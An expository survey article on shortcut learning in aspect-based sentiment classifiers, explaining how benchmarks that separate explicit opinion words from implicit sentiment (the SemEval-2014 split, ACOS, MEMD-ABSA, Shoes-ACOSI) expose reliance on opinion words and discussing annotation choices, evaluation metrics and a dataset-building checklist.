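# Shortcut learning in sentiment classifiers: reliance on explicit opinion words and how implicit-sentiment benchmarks expose it

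## Background: opinion words, implied judgements and shortcuts

A sentiment classifier is a program that assigns a polarity (positive, negative or neutral) to a piece of text. Companies use sentiment classifiers to follow what customers write about their products. A classifier may label a whole document, a single sentence or a single aspect, as the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) explains. An aspect is the thing being judged, such as a phone's camera or battery.

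Li, Zou and colleagues give the example "Great food but the service is dreadful" in *Learning Implicit Sentiment in Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis with Supervised Contrastive Pre-Training* (2021). A classifier that must give the whole sentence one label has no good answer. An aspect-level classifier receives the sentence together with an aspect, and should return "positive" for the food and "negative" for the service.

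Both answers are easy to find, because "great" stands next to "food" and "dreadful" follows "service". "Great" and "dreadful" are opinion words, which are words or phrases that themselves state a judgement of the aspect. Toprak, Jakob and Gurevych observed in *Sentence and Expression Level Annotation of Opinions in User-Generated Discourse* (2010) that such words suggest an evaluation even out of context. Their example is "nightmare", from a student's review of an online university.

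### Judgements without opinion words

People often make a judgement clear without using an opinion word, and readers infer it from context or common knowledge. Researchers call this implicit sentiment. Li and colleagues sorted examples from two standard review collections, both from the 2014 SemEval competition, by whether they contained an opinion word for the aspect being judged. They classified 27% of the restaurant examples and 30% of the laptop examples as implicit.

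One of Li and colleagues' restaurant examples is "The waiter poured water on my hand and walked away". It contains no negative words, but readers recognise the complaint because they know that a waiter should pour water into a glass and apologise for spilling it. Li and colleagues pair it with "The bartender continued to pour champagne from his reserve", which uses the same verb in a compliment. A dictionary that gave "pour" a fixed polarity would misjudge one of the two sentences.

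"Try the tandoori salmon!" contains no opinion word, so its sentiment has to be inferred. In *Reasoning Implicit Sentiment with Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2023) explain that the speaker is recommending the dish and that people recommend dishes they think taste good, so the polarity towards the salmon is positive. They report that almost all of the about twenty existing classifiers they tried label the salmon "neutral". This is only one example, but the error is what one would expect from a classifier that relies on opinion words.

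The judgement implied by "10 hours of battery life" depends on the number and on what the reader considers normal. Ten hours is good for a laptop, whereas "The battery life is probably an hour" is a complaint. The standard depends on the product rather than the wording, so ten hours would be poor for a wristwatch.

Some opinions can be classed as either explicit or implicit. *Developing a Comprehensive Framework for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish* (2025) lists "This ultrabook has a long battery life" among implicit opinions, but an annotator could just as reasonably mark "long" as an opinion word for the battery.

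### Older names for the same thing

The idea is older than the current term, and earlier researchers defined its scope differently. Toprak and colleagues, working on reviews of universities and online services, used the term "polar facts" for statements that anyone could in principle verify but that still count for or against the topic. In one example, a student reports counting three comments from the professors in a six-week class. Another writes of having "spent most of my time learning from my fellow students", which is a complaint about the professors in that review but would be praise in a review of the fellow students.

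Two annotators labelled these sentences independently. Toprak and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 on whether a sentence contained an explicit opinion and 0.56 on whether a sentence without one was a polar fact. Merging the two categories raised it to 0.75. The annotators agreed more on whether a sentence evaluated something than on whether it did so openly. For example, one labelled "The school has a reputation for making students work really hard" a fact, and the other labelled it an opinion. Any test set that separates explicit from implicit examples has some of this uncertainty.

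In the same annotations, 61% of the polar-fact targets that both annotators marked were negative, compared with 35% of the explicit opinion expressions. Toprak and colleagues suggest that reviewers tend to recount a bad experience as a series of events but say outright when an experience was good.

Russo, Caselli and Strapparava (2015), in *SemEval-2015 Task 9*, applied the term "implicit polarity" to events. They started from lists of 640 pleasant and unpleasant events that psychologists had compiled for studies of mood, and searched newspaper text for first-person reports of similar events. A typical sentence is "After having given a friend a lift home I was stopped by police." It mentions no product or aspect, and its polarity depends on whether the event was pleasant or unpleasant for the person who experienced it.

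Other work starts with an opinion the writer states explicitly and infers further opinions from it. *An Account of Opinion Implicatures* (Wiebe and Deng, 2014) gives rules for events that help or harm someone or something. If a person welcomes an event that helps X, the rules assign that person a positive attitude to both X and whoever caused the event. If the person welcomes an event that harms X, the rules assign a negative attitude to X but still a positive one to whoever caused the event. For example, "John was glad that Mary saved Bill" implies that John is positive towards both Bill and Mary, while people who are happy that Chavez has fallen are presumably negative towards Chavez. Further context can cancel these default inferences.

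Deng, Wiebe and Choi (2014), in *Joint Inference and Disambiguation of Implicit Sentiments via Implicature Constraints*, apply the rules to a writer who says that a reform would lower health care costs and calls this "a tremendous positive change". The writer is positive about the reform and negative about the costs. The opinion phrase is positive, so it has the wrong polarity for the aspect "costs".

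The term "implicit sentiment" covers more than any of the earlier terms. "Try the tandoori salmon!" is advice, so it is neither a verifiable fact nor a report of an event, although Fei and colleagues themselves describe implicit inputs as factual descriptions. All implicit cases lack an opinion word for the aspect in question, though the same sentence may contain opinion words for other aspects.

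### The classifiers

Researchers have used several generations of classifier on this problem. An attention network computes a weight for each word in the sentence, given the aspect, and bases its label mainly on the words with the highest weights. A graph network over a syntax tree passes information along the grammatical links between words, so that "dreadful" affects the label for "service" more than the label for "food". BERT is a language model that learns general patterns of English by filling in hidden words in a large body of text, and researchers then train it further on labelled reviews. A prompted large language model can work without labelled reviews, because the user supplies the sentence and asks in ordinary language for the polarity towards the aspect.

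Attention and graph networks depend on opinion words because of how they are built. Li and colleagues point out that both are designed to locate the expression that conveys the sentiment towards the aspect, which is usually an opinion word. BERT and its larger successors were trained on far more text and could in principle use the information it contains about waiters and batteries, but experiments are needed to show whether they do so when they assign a polarity.

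### Shortcuts

The suspected fault is called shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows on grassland but miss a cow on a beach, because grass was a good predictor of cows in its training pictures.

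They illustrated this by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network labelled new pictures with the same layout almost perfectly, but when position no longer predicted the shape, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to use position, and nothing in the training data indicated that people wanted it to use shape.

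The first test failed to expose the rule because researchers normally shuffle one collection of examples, train on part of it and test on the rest, so any cue that works in training also works in the test. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection in which text length was the misleading cue, concludes that a random 80/20 split of one dataset cannot detect shortcut learning.

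In sentiment classification, the candidate shortcut is to give the aspect the polarity of the opinion words in the sentence. In the restaurant test set of Li and colleagues, 76% of the examples contain an opinion word for the aspect. A classifier that used the shortcut to label all of those correctly, and picked one of the three labels at random for the rest, could score roughly 84%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Intervention Improves Implicit Sentiment Analysis*, write the rule as "good → positive" and illustrate it with a review in which "definitely good" describes the food and no opinion word describes the price. A classifier that relies on "good" may mislabel the price.

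*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which large language models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt also rely on simple, unreliable rules.

### Spurious cues and insufficient cues

"Good" is a different kind of cue from grass, and the difference affects what a better classifier should do. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of film reviews, where "Spielberg" predicts a positive label because reviewers have liked many of the director's films. Unlike "wonderful", the name itself expresses no approval.

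To separate the two kinds of word, Wang and Culotta paired sentences that had similar contexts but a different word in the same position, then compared their labels, coded as +1 and −1. A positive sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matched another positive one with "under the direction of kevin", so the difference was 0. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one, so the difference was 2. The average difference across all of a word's pairs estimates how much the word itself contributes to the label. The estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of the matches, so they also used the closeness of each match as evidence.

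Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe this contrast with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits the context would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example that lacks it, and that has a different label, would produce the label in question. Both are close to zero for a film title or a director's name such as "Spielberg", so a classifier should ignore these words. "Good" has a substantial probability of necessity, since replacing it in "the food was good" will often change the label. Its probability of sufficiency is well short of one, because "not good" is negative and "good food" doesn't determine the sentiment about the price. A classifier should therefore use "good" together with its context. It is clearer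 to call only words like "Spielberg" spurious and to call "good" insufficient, though some papers call both kinds of cue spurious.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a close parallel in image classification. Networks shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant classified it as an elephant. Texture is a real property of animals, but the networks relied on it alone.

Cues longer than one word can also mislead a classifier. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) constructs a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can still memorise the four phrases. It will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) counts every correlation between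 a single word and a label as spurious, even for a word like "amazing", but whether reliance on opinion words should be called a shortcut is disputed.

The two kinds of cue also fail in different places. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset whose reviewers like pizza. It is easy to imagine other reviewers who dislike pizza, but few who would use "amazing" as a negative word. A spurious cue like "pizza" is therefore most likely to fail on data from a new source, while an insufficient cue like "amazing" already fails in the original data when context overrides it or the writer expresses sentiment without it.

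An ordinary test set can therefore be informative if accuracy is measured separately on two subsets instead of averaged over the whole set. The explicit subset contains the test examples with an annotated opinion word for the aspect, and the implicit subset contains those without one. The explicit-implicit gap is a model's accuracy on the explicit subset minus its accuracy on the implicit subset. An altered-text test is a more direct check. The researcher edits a sentence in a controlled way and checks whether the prediction changes exactly when it should. Swapping "Spielberg" for another director should leave the label unchanged, while swapping "great" for "dreadful" should reverse it.

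### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier labels correctly. When one label is common, accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is. The restaurant test set holds 1,120 examples: 728 positive, 196 neutral and 196 negative. A program that always answers "positive" is right 728 times and has an accuracy of 65%.

Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring each label separately. Precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of examples with that true label that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the labels. The always-positive program has a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 1 on "positive", so its F1 on that label is 0.79. Its F1 on the other two labels is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.26,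 or 26 on the usual 100-point scale.

Suppose a second classifier also gets 728 examples right, but these consist of 468 positive, 130 neutral and 130 negative ones, and its errors are divided evenly between the two wrong labels. Its accuracy would again be 65%, and its macro-F1 would be 60.

Published tables sometimes confuse accuracy with F1. Li and colleagues give 65.54 as the accuracy of one BERT classifier on the implicit restaurant examples, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues reprint the number as an F1 score, as do Fei and colleagues. It is probably an accuracy, because 175 correct answers out of the implicit subset's 267 examples make 65.54%.

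## Dividing a test set by opinion-word annotation

Three groups of researchers produced the explicit and implicit subsets of the restaurant and laptop reviews. The organisers of SemEval-2014, a competition for language-processing systems, labelled the aspects and their polarities. In 2019, a group at Nanjing University marked the opinion words for a different purpose, and Li and colleagues combined the two sets of labels in 2021. The later groups reused the earlier labels, so decisions from 2014 and 2019 still determine which examples count as implicit.

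### The reviews and their labels

*SemEval-2014 Task 4* (Pontiki et al., 2014) describes 3,841 sentences from restaurant reviews and 3,845 from laptop reviews, with 800 of each reserved for testing. Annotators tagged every word or phrase that names an aspect, such as "hard disk" in "The hard disk is very noisy", and gave it a polarity. They did not tag aspects that the reviewer left unnamed, so they tagged nothing in "it's expensive".

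SemEval's annotators could label an aspect positive, negative, neutral or conflict, the last being for aspects that the reviewer both praises and criticises. *Task Description* gives an example of each: "I loved their fajitas" is positive, "I hated their fajitas" is negative, "The fajitas are their first plate" is neutral, and "The fajitas were great to taste, but not to see" is conflict. Conflict is rare, and most later researchers remove it. Removing the 14 conflict cases from the 1,134 restaurant test aspects leaves 1,120, and removing the 16 from the 654 laptop test aspects leaves 638. Li and colleagues use these totals, so one "example" in their counts is one aspect in one sentence.

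A graduate student tagged the first 300 sentences of each collection, and an expert linguist checked them. The student then tagged the rest under extended guidelines, consulting the linguist when unsure, and a third expert joined them to settle disagreements. Some disagreements were over whether a sentence expressed an opinion at all. "12.44 seconds boot time" could be praise, a complaint or a bare fact, and the annotators saw each sentence without the rest of the review. Such sentences have no obvious opinion word, so they are likely to end up in the implicit subset and probably make its polarity labels less reliable than those elsewhere.

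### Marking the opinion words

In *Target-oriented Opinion Words Extraction with Target-fused Neural Sequence Labeling*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2019) labelled the opinion words in the SemEval reviews by hand, though they were not studying implicit sentiment. They used the labels to train and test a program that takes a sentence and one of its aspects and returns the opinion words for that aspect.

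In this annotation, opinion words are terms that explicitly express an attitude. In "Waiters are very friendly and the pasta is out of this world", the opinion word for the waiters is "friendly", without "very", and the one for the pasta is the whole idiom "out of this world". The description of dim sum as "not outstanding, but good" contains two opinion words, "not outstanding" and "good", so a negation counts as part of the opinion word it negates. Two aspects can also share an opinion word.

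Two people annotated each sentence, and Fan and colleagues checked the conflicts. They then kept only sentences with at least one pair of aspect and opinion word, discarding those that had no aspect or expressed opinions only implicitly. The test data they released cover 865 restaurant aspects in 500 sentences and 482 laptop aspects in 343 sentences.

These files do not list implicit examples. An aspect may be missing from them because it has no opinion word or because the annotators overlooked one.

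### Sorting the examples

Li and colleagues first matched Fan and colleagues' annotations to the original SemEval files. They could not pair the two line by line because the released sentences were in a different order and some of the wording differed. Every aspect with a matching opinion word went into the explicit subset. They then checked the remaining examples by hand and added any that contained an opinion word for the aspect. The rest formed the implicit subset.

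| Data | Examples | Implicit | Implicit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, training | 3,602 | 1,030 | 28.59% |
| Restaurant, test | 1,120 | 267 | 23.84% |
| Restaurant, all | 4,722 | 1,297 | 27.47% |
| Laptop, training | 2,313 | 714 | 30.87% |
| Laptop, test | 638 | 174 | 27.27% |
| Laptop, all | 2,951 | 888 | 30.09% |

The percentages in the table come from Li and colleagues, and the implicit counts are calculated from them. The implicit shares that other papers usually quote, 27.47% and 30.09%, include the training data. The shares in the test sets, where researchers measure the explicit-implicit gap, are about three percentage points lower.

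The hand search seems to have changed little. In *Training Entire-Space Models for Target-oriented Opinion Words Extraction*, Li, Wang and Zhong (2022) restored the aspects that Fan and colleagues had dropped, but did not search them for missed opinion words. They counted 269 restaurant and 175 laptop test aspects without an opinion word, compared with 267 and 174 after the hand search. The training counts were 1,056 and 755, compared with 1,030 and 714. Part of this difference may come from conflict cases, which they did not remove. The subsets therefore depend almost entirely on the 2019 annotation.

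Later researchers have mostly reused the split unchanged, including Wang and colleagues (2022); Ouyang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Explicit Sentiment Augmentations*; and Nguyen, Luu and Dang (2026), in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning Augmentation in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. This makes their results comparable, but the same annotation errors affect them all.

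The counts still vary slightly from paper to paper. Ouyang and colleagues give 715 implicit laptop training examples, one more than the published percentage implies. *Implicit Sentiment Analysis Based on Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) gives 175 implicit laptop test examples instead of 174. Nguyen and colleagues reprint the percentage that corresponds to 174, but their own accuracies are only possible with 175. For example, 126 correct answers out of 175 is exactly 72.00%, but no number of correct answers out of 174 gives that score. One example changes a score by about half a percentage point, so papers that compare close results should state which count they used.

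### One sentence in both subsets

The restaurant test set contains the sentence "Try the rose roll (not on menu)." The SemEval annotators tagged two aspects in it, "rose roll" and "menu".

Fan and colleagues' annotators marked "Try" as the opinion word for "rose roll" and marked none for "menu". When Li and colleagues matched these annotations to the SemEval file, "rose roll" became an explicit example and "menu" was left for the hand search. A person rereading the sentence would find no word that judges the menu, since "not on" only tells diners that the dish isn't listed there. "Menu" therefore becomes an implicit example, and the sentence contributes one example to each subset.

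Both results are open to question. The reviewer does not seem to be judging the menu at all. And if "Try" is an opinion word, then "Try the tandoori salmon!" is explicit, although Fei and colleagues use it as their model case of implicit sentiment.

### Splitting by aspect or by sentence

A simpler procedure would classify a whole sentence as explicit if it contains any opinion word. It would put the menu in the explicit subset because of an opinion word about the rose roll.

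Many aspects without an opinion word share a sentence with an aspect that has one. In *A Better Choice*, Li, Wang and Zhong (2022) found that this was true of 92 out of 269 (34%) in the restaurant test set and 53 out of 175 (30%) in the laptop test set. Sorting by sentence instead of by aspect would move all of these into the explicit subset.

These are some of the most useful examples for detecting the shortcut, because the only opinion words in the sentence describe a different aspect. In the other 177 restaurant cases, the sentence contains no annotated opinion word that could mislead a classifier, so it can only err by failing to infer the judgement. Li and colleagues' implicit subset mixes the two kinds of example, but a researcher can separate them by recording whether another aspect in the sentence has an opinion word.

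Sorting by aspect is also necessary because implicit judgements in one sentence can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues quote a reviewer who complains that "All the money went into the interior decoration" and that "none of it went to the chefs". The SemEval label is positive for the decoration and negative for the chefs, and neither aspect has an opinion word.

Some annotations do not allow a split by aspect. Before Fan and colleagues, Wenya Wang and co-workers marked opinion words in the same reviews in 2016 and 2017, but did not link them to aspects. *Neural Aspect and Opinion Term Extraction with Mined Rules as Weak Supervision* (2019) counts 1,021 of these words in the 800 restaurant test sentences. The annotations show which sentences contain an opinion word, but not which aspect the word applies to.

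### Annotated words or a fixed lexicon

Hand annotation is slow, so a researcher with a new dataset may prefer a lexicon, a list of opinion words compiled in advance. An example counts as explicit if a listed word occurs in the sentence, or within a few words of the aspect. This method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it misses unlisted idioms such as "out of this world" and treats a listed word as an opinion even where the writer uses it neutrally or about something else.

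Fan and colleagues tested a comparably simple rule, which takes the adjective nearest to the aspect as its opinion word. On the restaurant reviews, the rule found 44% of the annotated opinion words, and 58% of the words it returned were correct. On the laptop reviews, the figures were 34% and 50%. In "The bread is top notch as well", it returned only "top". Fan and colleagues counted this as an error because they required the exact phrase. Dividing a test set only requires knowing whether an opinion word exists, so the rule would make fewer errors there than in their test. It would still label "I love the drinks" as implicit if there were no adjective nearby.

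Trained taggers do better but have their own bias towards returning an opinion word. Every aspect in Fan and colleagues' released data has one, so a tagger trained on them gets no examples where the right answer is "none". Li, Wang and Zhong trained a BERT-based tagger on these data and found that it returned opinion words for two aspects where the annotators had marked none. It returned "not" for the chef in "Even when the chef is not in the house", and "classics" for "Entrees" in a sentence listing "classics like lasagna".

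After being retrained with the missing aspects restored, the tagger correctly returned nothing for the chef and the entrees, but it also began to miss real opinion words. On the rose roll sentence, the original tagger returned "Try" for both aspects, which would have put both in the explicit subset. The retrained tagger returned nothing for either, which would have put both in the implicit subset. The human annotators put one aspect in each subset.

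Researchers can also create implicit examples by deleting words. *CEFER* (2022), a study of emotion recognition, uses tweets from a 2018 competition whose organisers had removed the explicit emotion words, so that programs had to infer the emotion mostly from context. This produces a large test set (28,757 tweets) with little effort. However, a person whose tweet became "I was so ___ when she left" had originally stated the feeling explicitly, and such tweets may differ from ones that never contained an emotion word.

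### Borderline opinion words

Verbs cause much of the difficulty. "Love" states an attitude, but "try" is a recommendation from which a reader infers one. Fan and colleagues' annotators marked "Try" as an opinion word for the rose roll but marked nothing for the chicken vindaloo in "If you like spicy food get the chicken vindaloo", although both sentences recommend a dish in the same way. Unless the hand search caught the inconsistency, the rose roll is an explicit example and the chicken vindaloo is an implicit one.

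Descriptive words are also hard to classify. Ouyang and colleagues underline "crushed" as the opinion word in a sentence about a crowded outdoor area, although the word describes the crowd and the reader must infer that the experience was unpleasant. Fan and colleagues' annotators marked "big" as an opinion word for the rolls in "those rolls were big, but not good and sashimi wasn't fresh". If annotators accept descriptions as opinion words, the implicit subset becomes smaller and loses its easier cases.

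The sushi sentence also shows why negation needs a rule. Fan and colleagues' annotators marked "not good" and "wasn't fresh", while Wenya Wang and colleagues marked "good" and "fresh" and labelled both words positive. Either annotation would put the sashimi in the explicit subset, but the two would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the opinion word has the same polarity as the aspect.

More recent guidelines settle some of these cases in advance. *Measuring Your ASTE Models in The Wild* (2023) does not count "definitely" or "very" alone as an opinion term, but it does count words about the user's experience or feelings about the purchase. This definition is broader than Fan and colleagues' and would leave fewer implicit examples.

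### Plain mentions

Implicit sentiment requires an implied judgement, but Li and colleagues' procedure checks only for opinion words. An aspect that a reviewer mentions without judging also lacks an opinion word, so it enters the implicit subset as a neutral example. The chicken parmigiana at the end of the list of "classics" is one such example, and the rose roll's menu is probably another. The figures of 27.47% and 30.09% are therefore shares of examples without an opinion word, and the shares that imply a judgement must be lower. How these neutral examples affect model scores is a separate problem that matters when interpreting the gap.

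Neutral examples are especially common in the laptop reviews, because reviewers often list features without comment. Pontiki and colleagues count 169 neutral and 128 negative examples in the laptop test set. Li and colleagues' table swaps the neutral and negative headings, and Ouyang and colleagues repeat the mistake, as do Nguyen and colleagues. Those tables therefore give the neutral share of the laptop test set as 20%, when the true figure is 26%.

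A plain mention can be hard to tell from an implied opinion. In the SemEval laptop reviews, the installation disk in "No installation disk (DVD) is included" is labeled neutral, but the burner in another reviewer's "Mine came at $1,700 w/o a DVD burner (!)" is labeled negative. Both sentences report a missing item, and the exclamation mark is the main sign that the second writer minded.

The annotation guidelines may have contributed to the problem. Simmering and Huoviala (2023), in *Large language models for aspect-based sentiment analysis*, had GPT-4 summarise the official SemEval guidelines, and its summary says that annotators should also choose neutral "when the sentiment is inferred but not explicit". If the summary is accurate, annotators who followed this rule would have labelled many implied complaints neutral. They did not always follow it, since the label for the unpaid chefs is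 negative. But a classifier that correctly infers a judgement may sometimes be marked wrong.

Other projects have adopted a similar rule deliberately. Under the guidelines of *Entity-Level Sentiment* (2024), annotators should label purely factual statements as neutral and rely as little as possible on outside knowledge. "The Rolling Stones album sold over 22 million copies" therefore counts as expressing no sentiment towards the band. A dataset labelled this way would contain few positive or negative implicit examples, even if many of its sentences lacked an opinion word.

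The files for Li and colleagues' split, released in the repository *SCAPT ABSA*, mark which aspects are implicit. A short program can therefore count the examples of each polarity, including neutral, in each subset.

### Agreement between annotators

None of the three groups reported annotator agreement for the labels that determine the split. Fan and colleagues report that two people annotated each sentence but not how often they agreed, and Li and colleagues do not say how many people did the hand search.

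Pontiki and colleagues give agreement figures only for broad categories, such as "food" and "service", in the restaurant reviews. One annotator checked an older set of category labels and agreed with them at an F1 of 92%, and with 87% of their polarities. Pontiki and colleagues say that categories were easier to label than individual aspects, so agreement on the aspects was probably lower. *Survey of Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis Datasets* (2022) lists uncertainty over the neutral label among the most common disagreements.

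Toprak and colleagues found a kappa of 0.61 for explicit opinions in other kinds of review, which is the closest available guide to whether new annotators would mark the same opinion words. The near-identical counts of 269 and 267 don't measure this agreement, because both derive from the same annotation. They confirm only that two groups matched the files in the same way.

### A checklist for a new dataset

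1. Write the definition of an opinion word before anyone starts, with rulings on recommendations ("try", "get"), idioms, descriptive words ("big", "crushed"), intensifiers and negation.
2. Annotate each aspect separately and record "none" as an answer, so that nobody later confuses an aspect without an opinion word with one that the annotators skipped.
3. Ask a further question about every "none": would a reader infer a judgement of this aspect? Keep plain mentions apart from implicit sentiment, and let the annotators see the whole review.
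4. Note whether the sentence contains an opinion word for a different aspect.
5. Have two people work independently, and publish their kappa on both questions as it stood before they resolved their disagreements.
6. If a lexicon or a tagger does the sorting, check a random sample from each subset by hand and report both kinds of error.
7. Release the label of every aspect together with its position in the original text, and give the number of positive, negative and neutral examples in each subset.

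## Choosing a second benchmark

An explicit-implicit gap on the SemEval-2014 reviews could partly reflect how a few annotators marked opinion words in 2019, or how people write about meals and laptops. Researchers can check this by testing the same classifier on other texts with other labels. Several datasets are available, but not all of them define "implicit" the same way.

### Implicit opinions and implicit aspects

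In many papers, "implicit" describes the aspect rather than the opinion. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compares how crowdworkers, students, experts and a language model label German restaurant reviews. The annotators had to identify implicit aspects, as in "It tasted really good", which judges the food without mentioning it. That sentence contains the opinion word "good", so a classifier that relies on opinion words would label it correctly, and a test made of such sentences could not expose the shortcut.

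The reverse case is "certain apps take seconds to respond", which names the aspect but contains no opinion word. A sentence can also lack both, as in the restaurant complaint "We left after ten minutes".

The two meanings of "implicit" produce very different figures for the same data. *From Annotation to Adaptation* (2025) reports that 0% of the aspects in the SemEval-2014 reviews are implicit, because SemEval's annotators tagged only aspects that the reviewer named. Li and colleagues report shares of 27% and 30% for the same reviews because they count missing opinion words instead. The 2025 paper also introduces a collection of sports feedback in which 35% of the aspects are implicit, but this figure doesn't show how many of the opinions are implicit. *SalAngaBhava* (2026), a dataset of market reviews in Sinhala, also uses "implicit" for aspects that the reviewer doesn't name.

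Confusing implicit aspects with implicit sentiment can make a gap in aspect classification look like one in sentiment classification. *Implicit and Explicit Aspect Extraction in Financial Microblogs* (2018) reports an accuracy of 0.82 on messages with explicit aspects and 0.35 on messages with implicit ones. The task was to assign each message to one of 32 aspect classes, so the 47-point difference does not measure polarity classification.

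A third meaning of "implicit" appears in *Comparing Without Saying* (2026), where the comparison is unstated. The paper introduces SUDO, a dataset of 2,075 beer reviews. Each pair of reviews is by the same person, and a program must work out which beer that person preferred. According to *XAI-enhanced Comparative Opinion Mining via Aspect-based Scoring and Semantic Reasoning* (2026), the label for an aspect such as aroma is "better" if the first review rates it higher than the second. Both reviews may contain many opinion words, as long as neither compares the two beers.

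A dataset's description is not enough reason to choose it, so it is safer to read a few of the examples its annotators labeled implicit and check them for opinion words.

### Review datasets that record missing opinion words

*Aspect-Category-Opinion-Sentiment Quadruple Extraction with Implicit Aspects and Opinions* (Cai, Xia and Yu, 2021) introduced two datasets, Restaurant-ACOS and Laptop-ACOS, that distinguish missing aspects from missing opinion words. "ACOS" stands for the four things annotators record for each judgement: the aspect, its category, the opinion word and the sentiment polarity. They write "Null" when the aspect or opinion word is missing.

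One review reads "Looks nice, and the surface is smooth, but certain apps take seconds to respond." It contains three judgements. "Smooth" is a positive opinion word for the surface, and "nice" is a positive opinion word for the phone's design, which the reviewer doesn't name. The apps receive a negative label with "Null" in place of an opinion word. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Sentiment Analysis via Latent Category Distribution and Constrained Decoding*, give another example, "apparently apple isn't even trying anymore", which is negative towards Apple without an opinion word. They also count the judgements of each kind:

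| Aspect | Opinion word | Restaurant-ACOS | Laptop-ACOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Present | 2,429 | 3,269 |
| Unnamed | Present | 530 | 910 |
| Named | Missing | 350 | 1,237 |
| Unnamed | Missing | 349 | 342 |
| All | | 3,658 | 5,758 |

The restaurant data come from 2,284 sentences and the laptop data from 4,076. Judgements without an opinion word make up 19% of the restaurant judgements and 27% of the laptop judgements. A comparison with the SemEval split should use only the judgements with a named aspect, because an unnamed aspect adds a separate difficulty. That leaves 1,237 implicit laptop examples, more than the 888 in the SemEval laptop reviews, but only 350 implicit restaurant examples.

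The ACOS datasets probably also contain fewer plain mentions, where the reviewer names an aspect without judging it. In ACOS, 4% of the restaurant judgements and 5% of the laptop judgements are neutral, compared with 18% of the examples in the SemEval restaurant test set and more in its laptop test set. An ACOS example without an opinion word is therefore more likely to imply a judgement than a SemEval one.

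The published scores do not measure the explicit-implicit gap, because the usual task is to extract all four parts of every judgement, and a single wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. *Shoes-ACOSI* (Peper, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports F1 scores of 62.26 on Restaurant-ACOS and 46.17 on Laptop-ACOS for the best trained model tested, and 51.13 and 32.75 for GPT-4 with ten worked examples in the prompt. A model that recognised the slow apps as a complaint would get no credit if it returned "take seconds" instead of "Null", or if it chose the wrong category. A researcher looking for the shortcut should instead supply the sentence and the aspect, ask only for the polarity, and score the examples with and without an opinion word separately.

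### Implicit opinions in five domains

*MEMD-ABSA* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2023) extends the ACOS labels to reviews of books, clothing, hotels, restaurants and laptops. The dataset has 18,094 sentences and 28,194 judgements. Annotators marked a judgement "IO" when its opinion was implicit and "IA" when its aspect was implicit. About 60% of the judgements have both a named aspect and an opinion word, about 30% lack one of the two, and about 7% lack both. These proportions are similar in all five domains.

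The rules for opinion words differ from those behind the SemEval split. Cai and colleagues' annotators included intensifiers, so "very friendly" would be a single opinion, whereas Fan and colleagues' annotators marked only "friendly". In difficult cases, Cai and colleagues' annotators checked the MPQA Subjectivity Lexicon, a published list of opinion words, before considering whether the opinion was implicit. This makes borderline decisions easier to repeat, but some examples may count as implicit only because the list lacks a word. Two annotators' judgements matched with an average F1 of 68.52%, which Cai and colleagues consider high. The measure is strict because all four parts of each judgement had to match.

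Two of the five domains need care. In the hotel reviews, 95.5% of the judgements are positive, so a classifier could reach that accuracy by always answering "positive". The laptop domain has 4,076 sentences and 5,758 judgements, the same as Laptop-ACOS, and is very probably the same data. Anyone who uses both datasets should count the laptop reviews only once.

### Marking the words that imply an opinion

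The label "null" records that an opinion word is missing but not how readers infer the opinion. For Shoes-ACOSI, Peper and colleagues had annotators mark the shortest span that implies the opinion. In the phone review, they would mark "take seconds to respond". They used "null" only when the opinion depended on the whole text. A separate flag records whether each opinion is explicit or implicit.

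The dataset contains 4,877 judgements from 1,147 reviews on shoe retailers' websites. Peper and colleagues chose reviews of two to five sentences and sampled them evenly across star ratings, so complaints are well represented. About 30% of the judgements have an implicit opinion, and half have an unnamed aspect. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the average review scores −0.214 on its implicit judgements and −0.003 on its explicit ones. The lower implicit score fits Toprak and colleagues' finding that reviewers often complain by recounting facts.

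The best model had an F1 of only 17.24 on the full task, and GPT-4 scored 14.14. However, implicit opinions account for only part of the difficulty. When Peper and colleagues replaced the implicit spans with "null", the best score rose only to 19.66. The reviews are more than twice as long as those in the ACOS datasets and contain an average of 4.3 judgements each, so models have many more chances to make errors.

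All the models extracted implicit opinions less accurately than explicit ones. This doesn't necessarily mean they failed to understand them, because implicit spans are longer and an answer that is one word too short counts as wrong. The human annotators had trouble with the boundaries too. Two product-design students annotated each review, and their kappa was 0.41 for the aspect and opinion spans and 0.53 for the other labels.

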